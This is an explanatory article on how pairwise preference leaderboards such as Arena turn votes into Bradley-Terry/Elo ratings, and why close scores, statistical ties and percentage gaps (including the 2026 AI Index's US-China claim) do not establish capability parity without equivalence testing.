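# What Pairwise Preference Leaderboards Show About Capability Parity Between AI Models

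## How pairwise votes become a rating

A pairwise preference leaderboard ranks AI models by comparing them two at a time. Two models answer the same prompt, and a person, or sometimes another AI model, picks the better answer. A statistical method then turns the wins and losses into one number per model, on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. The best-known of these leaderboards is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. As of 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models, ranked using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). AI companies, researchers and news outlets cite the scores, and people often take two close scores as proof that the models are equally capable. Whether that is justified depends first on how votes become scores.

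Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, applied the formula behind these ratings to chess tournaments in 1929, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Arpad Elo's chess rating system uses the same formula. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) applied it to chatbots. Its first table covered nine models and about 4,700 votes, and the group's own model, Vicuna-13B, ranked first with a rating of 1169.

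### A battle

Arena calls each comparison a battle. A user types a prompt on any subject, and Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user can vote at once or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two buttons for people who cannot choose, "tie" and "both are bad". After the vote, Arena reveals the names and draws new models for the next battle. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (Arena, 2026) describes the same sequence for the current site.

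According to Arena's *FAQ*, the leaderboard counts only votes cast before the models' names appear. Votes from a separate mode, in which users pick the two models themselves, do not count. Chiang and colleagues also filter out conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker.

Very little of all this reaches the rating. When LMArena published Arena-Rank, the code behind its boards, it included a short example that fits a leaderboard from real data. The example loads three columns: the first model, the second model and the winner. The prompt and the two answers play no part, and neither does the question of whether either answer was correct. (An extended version of the method adds terms for the style of the answers.)

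### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each AI model a single strength and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths. For models A and B with strengths a and b, it is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If models A and B have equal strengths, A's predicted chance of winning is one half. The difference between their strengths, a − b, is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If every strength goes up by the same amount, no prediction changes, so the scale has no natural zero and a leaderboard's operator has to choose one.

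Strengths in this form are small decimals, and leaderboards convert them to the Elo scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The conversion multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adds a constant, usually 1000. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024), call the step purely cosmetic. They give the multiplier as 400, which holds for logarithms in base 10; the natural logarithms of the formula above need 173.7. On the Elo scale the formula becomes

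P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% | 1.04 to 1 |
| 24 | 53.4% | 1.15 to 1 |
| 39 | 55.6% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

When two models have nearly equal ratings, widening the gap by seven points raises the higher-rated model's win rate by about one percentage point. A model with a 100-point lead still loses 36 of every 100 battles, even though that lead looks large on a leaderboard.

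### Fitting three models by hand

Suppose there are three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar. Ash and Birch are compared in 100 battles. Ash wins 50, Birch wins 30 and 20 are ties. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model, so the result is 60 to 40 for Ash. Birch then beats Cedar, also by 60 to 40.

A 60 to 40 vote split gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which correspond to a rating gap of 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points. If Ash beats Birch and Birch beats Cedar, both by 60 to 40, then fixing Birch at 1000 puts Ash at 1070 and Cedar at 930. Ash and Cedar have never been compared directly, but the gap between them is 141 points before rounding, so Ash should win 69% of the time.

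If they now meet 100 times and Ash wins 75, that result alone implies a gap of 191 points, which the other two results contradict. No set of ratings matches all three results exactly, so the fit uses maximum likelihood, choosing the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. Each battle adds y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P) to the log-likelihood, where P is the predicted chance that the first model wins and y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. At the maximum, every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which makes it possible to find the ratings with a pocket calculator.

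Ash has 60 + 75 = 135 wins. The results are symmetrical around Birch, so Birch stays at 1000, Ash is at 1000 + d and Cedar is at 1000 − d. The correct d makes Ash's predicted wins, against Birch at a gap of d and against Cedar at a gap of 2d, add up to 135. A d of 70 gives 129 wins and a d of 100 gives 140. A d of 86 gives 135, so the ratings are 1086 for Ash, 1000 for Birch and 914 for Cedar.

These ratings imply that Ash wins 62% of the time against Birch and 73% against Cedar, compared with 60% and 75% in the actual votes. Some misfit is normal when three results are fitted with one score per model, and it can become serious when models have particular strengths against particular opponents. Ash's lead over Birch also grew from 70 points to 86, although no new vote compared the two. This is because a leaderboard gap summarises each model's record against the whole field, which can differ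 from the head-to-head record.

A model's rating can depend on which opponents it meets. Chiang and colleagues drew closely matched pairs more often because votes on those pairs are more useful for ranking the models. They then weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing its pair, so that the rating would reflect an even mix of pairs.

### Online updates and the batch fit

Elo's own procedure never looks at the whole record. After each game it adjusts the two players' ratings and moves on:

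new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result comes from the formula above, and K scales the change in rating. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) walks through Arena's early code, which used K = 4. With that value, when two equally rated models meet, the winner gains 2 points and the loser loses 2. A model that beats an opponent rated 100 points higher gains 2.6.

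*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), which proposes an arena where AI agents carry out tasks on a computer, derives this update from the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Each update is a small gradient step that raises the likelihood of the latest vote. The online ratings and the batch fit thus estimate the same quantity, but the online ratings depend on the order of the votes and give recent votes the most weight. For two evenly matched models that play only each other, with K at 4, a vote loses half its influence on the rating gap after about 60 further battles. Chance alone keeps the gap varying around its true value of zero with a standard deviation of about 26 points, however many votes are added. Angelopoulos and colleagues note more generally that an online score never converges, which is useful when the players change but a drawback otherwise.

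Elo's method suits chess because players' skill changes and because games take place all over the world, so each result can update the ratings locally. In December 2023, Arena explained that it had given up online Elo because neither reason applies to AI models: it holds every vote in one place, and most models stay the same after release. Arena had already tried to stabilize the online ratings by shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and computing scores for each. This gave stable scores, but the confidence intervals were too wide. The batch fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. Average ratings and ranks barely changed with the switch, and the intervals were now wider for new models with few votes, as they should be.

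The batch fit assumes that each name on the leaderboard refers to one unchanging model. But companies can change a hosted model without notice, and Arena initially combined the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. Arena could not at first tell whether users preferred the older model or whether the users and opponents had changed in between, so it put the March version back online to collect new votes.

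A fit also needs a connected record. If Ash had never lost, no finite rating would be high enough for it, because every increase would make its record more probable. If one group of models had never met another, the ratings within each group would be meaningful, but the gap between the groups could be any size. The mathematician Lester Ford's exact condition, which Kovuru and Jannu restate, is that a chain of wins and a chain of losses must join every competitor to every other. New models often don't meet this condition in their first few battles. Kovuru and Jannu therefore add a small penalty that pulls extreme ratings towards the middle, and withhold a newcomer's fitted rating until it has fought 30 battles.

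Arena's ratings depend a good deal on such chains, because its list runs from chatbots of early 2023 to the models of November 2026. When Arena released its past leaderboards as a dataset, it said that the average score of the top five text models had risen from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500 in less than three years. Few if any users have directly compared models from the two ends of that range, so the distance between them is the sum of many smaller gaps between models that were on the site at the same time.

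### Ties

Counting a tie as half a win keeps the mathematics simple. Kovuru and Jannu consider it appropriate to add a parameter for how often ties occur instead, if ties are frequent enough to estimate it. They record "both unacceptable" as a separate label but count it as a tie when fitting the ratings, because it indicates no preference.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model narrows the gap between their ratings, because it pulls the pair's win rate towards 50%. In one of Arena's text tables from November 2026, which counted ties, first and eighth place were 25 points apart, at 1526 and 1501. In the version that leaves ties out, they were 31 points apart, at 1550 and 1519. The leader's vote count fell from 4,273 to 3,309 between the two tables, so more than a fifth of its battles had ended without a winner.

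### A language model as the voter

The fitting method is the same whoever votes. An LLM judge, a large language model, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and its verdicts are recorded in the same three columns as a user's votes. LLM judges are fast and cheap, and every model can be given the same prompts.

In a full tournament, every model meets every other on a fixed list of prompts, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the verdicts into ratings as before. The number of judgments grows quickly as models are added. Twenty models make 190 pairs, which takes 95,000 judgments on 500 prompts. To save money, many evaluations compare every model with one fixed reference model, which takes only 9,500. They usually report each model's win rate against the reference, p, which the inverted Elo formula converts into a rating gap of 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)). A 60% win rate is a gap of about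 70 points.

Comparing models only with a shared reference takes fewer battles, but it leaves their results against each other to be inferred. If X beats the reference 60% of the time and Y beats it 55% of the time, the formula implies that X would beat Y in 55% of battles, though no judge has compared them. The reference must also be roughly as strong as the models being rated. Models that beat it 95% and 97% of the time have almost identical win rates, but the conversion puts them 92 points apart because of a difference of two verdicts in a hundred.

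Both humans and language models have judged these comparisons from the start. Before LMSYS opened its arena, it tested Vicuna on questions written by GPT-4, had GPT-4 judge the answers, and reported win rates. Chiang and colleagues later had one judge compare GPT-4 with Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat on samples of 30 Arena prompts per topic. GPT-4's win rate was 96.7% on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. These rates correspond to Elo leads of about 585 and 23 points. *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica* (2024) presents a package that offers Elo, Bradley-Terry and average win rate, and reproduces the scores of both Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard, a benchmark that relies on an LLM judge.

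### Reading the board of November 2026

Arena's overview page for 22 November 2026 gives only scores. Confidence intervals and votes per model are in the 16 to 22 November edition of *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's boards on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The words in brackets after each model's name are settings for how much reasoning it does before it answers.

| Rank | Model | Company | Score | Votes | Expected win rate of the top model against it |
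|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | Google | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 | 53.4% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 (Max) | Moonshot | 1488 ±4 | 44,364 | 55.6% |

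The last column shows the result of applying the Elo formula to the published scores. The vote count is the number of battles each model has appeared in, and the figure after ± is half the width of the confidence interval, which narrows as votes come in. The scores on Arena's page are within a point of these, though the page lists Neon at a different setting.

Scores at the top are very close. Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 51 battles in 100 against the second-place model and about 54 in 100 against the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7 (High), which scored 1501. A new model's score can shift within days. Neon (High) scored 1518 on 18 November, just after Arena (2026) listed it, and 1513 in the table for the full week.

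Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same score to the nearest point, one based on about 5,000 votes and the other on more than 84,000. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that each would win 500 of a thousand battles between them, counting a tie as half a win for each. IT之家 cautions alongside the leaderboard that the rankings reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

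## What it means to say that one model matches another

Equal Arena scores, such as those of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, predict only that voters will prefer each model equally often. People who say that one model "matches" another usually mean more than that. They may mean that the two solve the same share of problems, that a business could swap one for the other, or that one company has caught up with its rival. One of these claims can be true of a pair of models while another is false, as with the invented pairs below.

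### Equal votes and equal success

Preference parity, the claim closest to the ratings, means that a particular group of voters, on a particular set of prompts, chooses two models about equally often. Suppose that Elm and Fir each win 500 of the 1,000 battles between them, but on 200 accounting problems with known answers, Elm solves 180 and Fir solves 140. The models can have preference parity despite this gap in average success if Fir lays out its wrong answers neatly and voters don't check the sums.

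Two models have equal average success when they solve the same share of a stated set of tasks. For example, on a set of 50 coding tasks and 50 translation tasks, the models Hazel and Holly might each solve 70. Hazel solves 45 of the coding tasks and 25 of the translations, while Holly solves 25 and 45. Despite the equal averages, a translation agency that replaced Holly with Hazel would see its failures rise from 5 in 50 to 25 in 50.

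Real models show similar differences. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analyzed the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation. They labelled these dimensions as skills, such as long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with Arena ratings of 1322 and 1316, a gap that predicts a 50.9% win rate, had very different skill profiles. These profiles come from the benchmark scores, though the skill labels are a matter of interpretation.

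Two models with the same average score can also differ in how reliably they succeed. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) estimates how often a model succeeds on the same question when the wording changes. On a test of whether models call software tools correctly, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal averages. GPT-5.4-Mini succeeded at least some of the time on fewer tasks, but it succeeded reliably on more. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs it to succeed once or every time. Across all the models in the study, ranking by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking by reliability, but the two orders differed among models a few points from each other, which is where people make parity claims.

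### When one model can replace another

A buyer who wants to replace one model with another needs equal success on every kind of task, and sometimes needs the same answers too. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Pairs of models that scored above 60% still gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions. They conclude that models with equal scores get different questions right. The rate of differing answers is only an upper limit on how often this happens, because it also counts questions that both models got wrong with different answers.

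The evidence on the consequences is stronger. In one simulation, two annotators labelled 10,000 patient records for side effects of a new drug, with accuracies of 93.6% and 93.8%. The first mostly missed side effects in patients who had taken the drug, and the second mostly missed them in the comparison group. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the analysis, but the first annotator's labels gave an estimate of 0.37 and the second's gave 1.43. A third annotator was only 85% accurate but made random errors, and its labels gave a closer estimate than either, 0.62.

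Yang and Wang also reanalysed a real trial of a reading programme, using eight language models instead of people to grade the pupils' essays. The estimated benefit was positive with every model, but it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 with the human graders. In a second reanalysis, of Russian state television news, the original finding held with some models and was reversed with others.

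The claim that two models are equal on every kind of task becomes stricter as the tasks are sorted more finely. Suppose two models, Larch and Linden, each solve 90 of 100 coding tasks and 90 of 100 translations, so they are equal in both subjects. Each subject includes ten very hard tasks. Larch solves none of these and all of the rest, while Linden solves eight of them and makes careless mistakes on eight easier ones. A company with routine work might prefer Larch. A research laboratory, or a government worried about misuse, would care about Linden's ability to solve the very hard tasks.

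In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, called Chinese models "broadly comparable" with leading foreign ones in basic capabilities, but pointed to weaknesses in more demanding reasoning and tool use.

### Months behind

Suppose two models, Maple and Myrtle, each solve eight of the same ten very hard tasks. Maple came out in January and Myrtle in September. They are equal on the hardest tasks, but Myrtle's maker reached that level eight months later, and Maple's maker may have built a better model since.

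A claim that one model is some number of months behind another can refer to a backward-looking or a forward-looking gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blog post about the Chinese company Moonshot's model Kimi K3, distinguishes the two. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, so it is a forecast.

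The size of the gap also depends on the index used to measure it. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, scaling01 put its backward-looking gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index. The gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, though that estimate used a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, whereas Epoch's index takes account of how hard each benchmark is. The forward-looking gap was longer still. Based on its trend lines, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview 11 months after that model's April 2026 release.

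Kimi K3 also led WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that models have built. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it trailed an OpenAI model that was seven months old, and UK AISI and CAISI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly below the newest frontier models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, nevertheless gave a report on the state of the race the title "China has caught up in frontier AI", as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce recounted in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

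The amount of capability that a month's lag represents also varies. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A four-month lag therefore equals 2 points at the slower pace and nearly 5 at the faster one. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones in 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points. That is more than four months' progress at either pace, so the frontier probably moved faster than 14 points a year in 2026. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

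### The "effectively closed" gap in the 2026 AI Index

The most widely reported parity claim of 2026 comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The highlights of its technical performance chapter include the claim that the US-China gap in model performance "has effectively closed". The evidence is two Arena ratings from March 2026, when the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI describes the difference as a 2.7% lead.

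News outlets quickly reported the claim. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026), gave both the 39 points and the 2.7%. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, ran the story as *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). China Daily was still repeating the claim in October.

The 2.7% figure is the 39-point gap divided by the lower score, 1,464. But the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, and moving it changes the percentage without changing any predicted win rate.

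| Change to every score | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Lead in percent | Expected win rate of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 55.6% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 60.9% | 55.6% |

Temperature scales work the same way. A day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as one at 10 °C, because the ratio is different in Fahrenheit.

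The size of a percentage lead also depends on the divisor. Stanford HAI reports scores of 1,503 for the best closed model and 1,454 for the best open-weight model, and gives the lead as 3.3% in the chapter's highlights and 3.4% in its main text. The 49-point lead is 3.3% of the higher score and 3.4% of the lower one.

A gap stated as a percentage is also easy to compare with percentages that measure something else. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures come from the previous year's Index, in which Stanford HAI compared the accuracy of the two countries' models on four benchmarks at the end of 2023. They are differences in the share of questions answered correctly, so they are on a different scale from the 2.7%, which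 is based on a ratio of Arena scores. On the same four benchmarks, the gaps had already narrowed to between 0.3 and 8.1 points by the end of 2024, which is better evidence of catching up than The Next Web's comparison.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it put the gap at around 3%, according to China Daily, which printed that figure in the same article as Stanford's 2.7%. Combining the Stanford and Bloomberg series would make it look as if the gap had more than tripled between March and May.

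The win rate avoids these problems, because a 39-point gap converts to 55.6% wherever the scale's zero is set. The conversion can still be done incorrectly. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) gives a 53% chance that Arena's top model beats one 50 points below it. The Elo formula gives 57%, and the lower figure results from using e where the formula has 10.

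The narrowing that Stanford HAI describes did occur in the votes. Rogelberg puts the American lead in May 2023 at more than 300 points, which corresponds to a win rate of at least 85%. In February 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the best American model, which gives the American model a win rate of 50.7%. Stanford HAI's word "matched" is fair for that difference. Whether the gap is "effectively closed" at a win rate of 55.6% depends on how large a difference one is prepared to ignore. Statisticians call this limit an equivalence margin and fix it in advance.

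Stanford HAI itself warns in its chapter that users' preferences may not match correctness or represent how people use the models. It cites research by Singh and colleagues (2025) on voters' biases towards longer answers and certain styles, and on companies that could test or swap model variants outside the public record. It also notes that a high rank may partly reflect adaptation to the platform, that confidence intervals overlap for many of the leading models, and that Arena offers a complementary view rather than an absolute score of quality. Most of these substantial caveats appear several pages after the highlight that the news reports picked up, while the chapter's overview describes capability as "no longer a clear differentiator".

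### From equal ratings to equal capability

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a test score is never a direct measurement of capability. It supports a conclusion about capability only together with a theory of what being capable at the task means, and they want evaluators to state that theory openly. For two models with equal ratings, the conclusion that they are equally capable at some kind of work needs five premises:

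1. The ratings are precise enough to rule out a difference that would matter.
2. One score per model captures how this particular pair compares.
3. Voters, or the LLM judges that stand in for them, prefer the better answer.
4. The prompts are of the kind that the claim is about.
5. The rated model is the one that the claim is about, and nobody picked it in a way that flatters it.

Equal but imprecise ratings show only that nobody has found a difference yet. If a new model scores 1500 ±30 and an established model scores 1500 with almost no uncertainty, the new model's true win rate against it could be from about 46% to 54%.

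Two models with the same score may lack even preference parity if one score per model is not enough to describe the votes. Juniper and Laurel could both score 1500 even though Juniper beats Laurel 60% of the time, if Juniper does slightly worse than Laurel against every other model. A score can also combine votes from groups of people who disagree. Moondra and colleagues divided about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models by the language of the conversation and fitted separate rankings. The five models ranked highest overall each moved by an average of 5 to 14 places from one language family to another. xAI's Grok-4, one of the five, came last for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this movement may be due to chance, because some languages had few votes.

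When voters do not reliably prefer the better answer, two models can be truly equal in voter preference, as Elm and Fir are, and this can still show little about their success. The error can go either way, since voters' taste for a certain style may hide a difference in accuracy or make up for one.

The choice of prompts matters most for claims about difficult work. Suppose that two models do equally well on 95% of the prompts, that only one can answer the remaining 5%, and that voters always notice the difference. The stronger model then wins half of the ordinary battles and all of the hard ones, or 52.5% overall, which is a lead of 17 points. This lead is smaller than the gap that Stanford HAI called effectively closed, even though only one model can answer the hardest 5% of the prompts. If users rarely typed such prompts, or could not judge the answers, the gap would be close to zero.

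If the fifth premise fails, the parity claim may be true of a different model from the one in question. A customer who pays for a lower reasoning setting than the one listed on Arena gets different answers from those that earned the score. A company may also submit a version tuned for the site. Stanford HAI reports that Meta was criticised in 2025 for using specialised variants of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard rankings, though Meta disputed the claims.

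If a premise fails, the ratings are no longer a reason to think the two models are equal. The models may still be equal, and other evidence, such as tests with checkable answers, may support that claim.

A rating gap can show a capability gap only if the same premises hold. Suppose two models answer exactly the same questions correctly, but voters prefer the first model's layout by 57 to 43 on 80% of the prompts and split evenly on the rest. Neither model can do anything the other cannot, yet the first wins 55.6% of the battles and leads by 39 points. Claude Opus 4.6 led Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by the same margin in March 2026.

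## Confidence intervals, statistical ties and proof of equivalence

Arena shows a margin of error beside each score, and journalists often treat two models as tied when the gap between them is within it. In mid-November 2026 IT之家 reported Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon as joint first because their scores, 1526 and 1522, were only four points apart. Such a tie means that the votes don't show that voters prefer either model. Showing that voters like them equally requires enough votes to rule out every gap that would matter, and many tied pairs don't have enough.

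### Where a rating's interval comes from

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of an experiment. For a rating, a repetition would mean collecting the same number of votes again from similar users with similar prompts.

Two common ways to calculate the interval are the bootstrap and a formula. The bootstrap draws battles from the record at random, putting each one back after the draw, until it has a new record as long as the old one, and then fits the ratings again. After many repeats, a model's interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its ratings. Arena's early code used the bootstrap. Arena-Rank uses a formula, and LMArena reports that this and other changes made the code more than 30 times faster.

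The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of votes, but also on the opponents. In the Bradley-Terry model, a battle adds information in proportion to P(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance that the first model wins. This value is 0.25 for an even battle but only 0.08 against an opponent 400 points weaker, because the stronger model is already expected to win about 91% of the time. It therefore takes about three such battles to narrow the interval as much as one even battle.

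A simple calculation gives a fair estimate of the interval's width for a model that mostly meets opponents of similar strength. Near 50%, one rating point equals 0.144 percentage points of win rate. A single battle's result has a standard deviation of 0.5 without ties, or about 0.44 if 23% of battles are ties, which was Carbon's share in mid-November. The half-width in rating points is then 1.96 × 0.44 / 0.00144 (about 600) divided by the square root of the number of votes. The published column in this table comes from Arena's mid-November board.

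| Model | Votes | Half-width by hand | Published half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from the research institute Ai2 | 819 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,273 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20,779 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,375 | 2 | 3 |

The hand calculation treats the opponents' ratings as exact, although they are estimates, and leaves out the weights that Arena-Rank applies for models with few battles. That may be why the published intervals are slightly wider than the hand-calculated ones for the models with more votes.

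Halving a confidence interval takes four times as many votes, and a model may never get that many. In the second half of November, Argon's vote count rose from 20,779 to 28,856, while Carbon's fell from 4,273 to 4,255, so Carbon's interval stayed at ±10.

The confidence interval reflects only random variation in the votes. It does not account for changes in the users, their prompts or the leaderboard's own conventions. Carbon scores 1526 ±10 on Arena's board with ties and 1550 ±13 on the one without them, and neither interval contains the other score. Argon's score rises by about as much, so the gap between the two models hardly changes.

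Each confidence interval covers one model's score, but a parity claim is about the gap between two scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the half-width of the interval for the gap is √(a² + b²), where a and b are the half-widths for the two scores.

### Rank spreads and chains of ties

In November 2025, Arena began publishing a rank spread beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above the model's lower limit.

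On the board for 22 November 2026, Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537. No model's interval lies wholly above that, so its best rank is 1. Two models, Argon at 1525 and Gemini 4 Neon at 1522, have upper limits above 1517, so Carbon could rank as low as third. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1511 ±6, which gives it an upper limit of 1517, so whether Carbon could be fourth depends on decimals that Arena does not print. On the board that IT之家 published on 30 November, Muse Wonder had gained a point and Carbon's spread was 1 to 4, although Carbon's score and interval had not changed.

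Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a generous standard. In mid-November, Carbon's spread was 1 to 3 and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 3 to 10. Both spreads include third place, so the models count as tied, but their score intervals, 1516 to 1536 and 1501 to 1513, do not overlap. Carbon led by 19 ±12 points. Taken literally, the rule ties Carbon with every model down to eighth place, 25 points behind. The spreads overlap because Carbon could be third under some possible scores and Opus 5.5 could be third under others, but no scores within the published intervals put Opus 5.5 ahead of Carbon.

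Checking by eye whether two intervals overlap is stricter than this but still misses real differences. On IT之家's table for 22 November, Argon (1520 ±5) and Muse Wonder (1511 ±6) overlap between 1515 and 1517. The gap is 9 points with a half-width of √(25 + 36), or 7.8, so its interval runs from about 1 to 17 and excludes zero. The scores' intervals overlap because their half-widths add up to 11, which is more than the gap, but it is unlikely that one score is at the bottom of its range while the other is at the top.

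Ties also fail to carry over from one pair to the next. These are four models from the same table, compared in order of rank:

| Pair | Gap in points | Distinguishable at the 95% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon and Argon | 7 ±11 | No |
| Argon and Neon | 7 ±10 | No |
| Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 ±13 | No |
| Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 | 24 ±13 | Yes |

A statistical tie does not mean that two models are equal. Ties in the first three rows link Carbon to Fable 5.2, yet Carbon is ahead by between 11 and 37 points. A long enough chain of ties could link the top of the leaderboard to models hundreds of points lower.

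### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equal and measures the evidence against that assumption. With few votes, there is too little evidence to reject it, so a model with ten votes would tie with nearly every other model on the leaderboard. Krishnamachari (2026) warns in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for engineers and computer scientists, that a non-significant result is consistent with both equivalence and too little data.

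An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least some margin, and checks for evidence that they don't. The analyst picks the margin m in advance and then runs two one-sided tests, usually at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out model A being better than model B by m or more, and the other checks whether they rule out A being worse by m or more. The analyst concludes that the models are equivalent within the margin only if the data rule out both.

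This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and +m. Two tests at 5% each still give an error rate of at most 5% overall, because the true gap cannot be above m and below −m at once. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the 90% interval. Krishnamachari recommends the 95% interval, which makes equivalence a little harder to establish.

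A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two tests. A company considering a switch to a cheaper model needs to know that the cheaper model isn't worse by more than the margin, but doesn't need to rule out that it's better.

Two models can be statistically different and still equivalent for practical purposes. With an equivalence margin of 10 points, a gap of 4 ±2 is a real difference but too small to matter, while a gap of 7 ±30 shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

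### Two pairs from November 2026

The following examples use a margin of 10 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%. This margin is only an illustration, since Arena's tie rule does not have one.

Carbon leads Argon by 7 points on the 22 November board. The standard error is the typical size of the error in a score. Dividing each half-width by 1.96 gives a standard error of 5.10 for Carbon and 2.55 for Argon. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(5.10² + 2.55²), or 5.70. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a 90% half-width of 9.4 points for the gap.

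Fable 5.2 (1503 ±9) and Claude Opus 4.6 (1503 ±3) have standard errors of 4.59 and 1.53. The gap between their scores has a standard error of 4.84, so its 90% confidence interval has a half-width of 8.0.

| Pair | 95% interval for the gap | 90% interval for the gap | Shown to differ? | Shown equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon and Argon | −4.2 to 18.2 | −2.4 to 16.4 | No | No |
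| Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 | −9.5 to 9.5 | −8.0 to 8.0 | No | Yes |

Both pairs are statistical ties, but only the second has been shown to be equivalent. The votes for Carbon and Argon are compatible with no gap and with a gap of 16 points. They do show that Carbon is at most 3 points worse than Argon, and that Argon is at most 20 points worse than Carbon. Collecting more votes on Carbon alone would probably not establish equivalence within 10 points. If the true gap is 7 points, the half-width of the 90% interval would have to shrink to 3, but the uncertainty in Argon's score alone accounts for 4.2.

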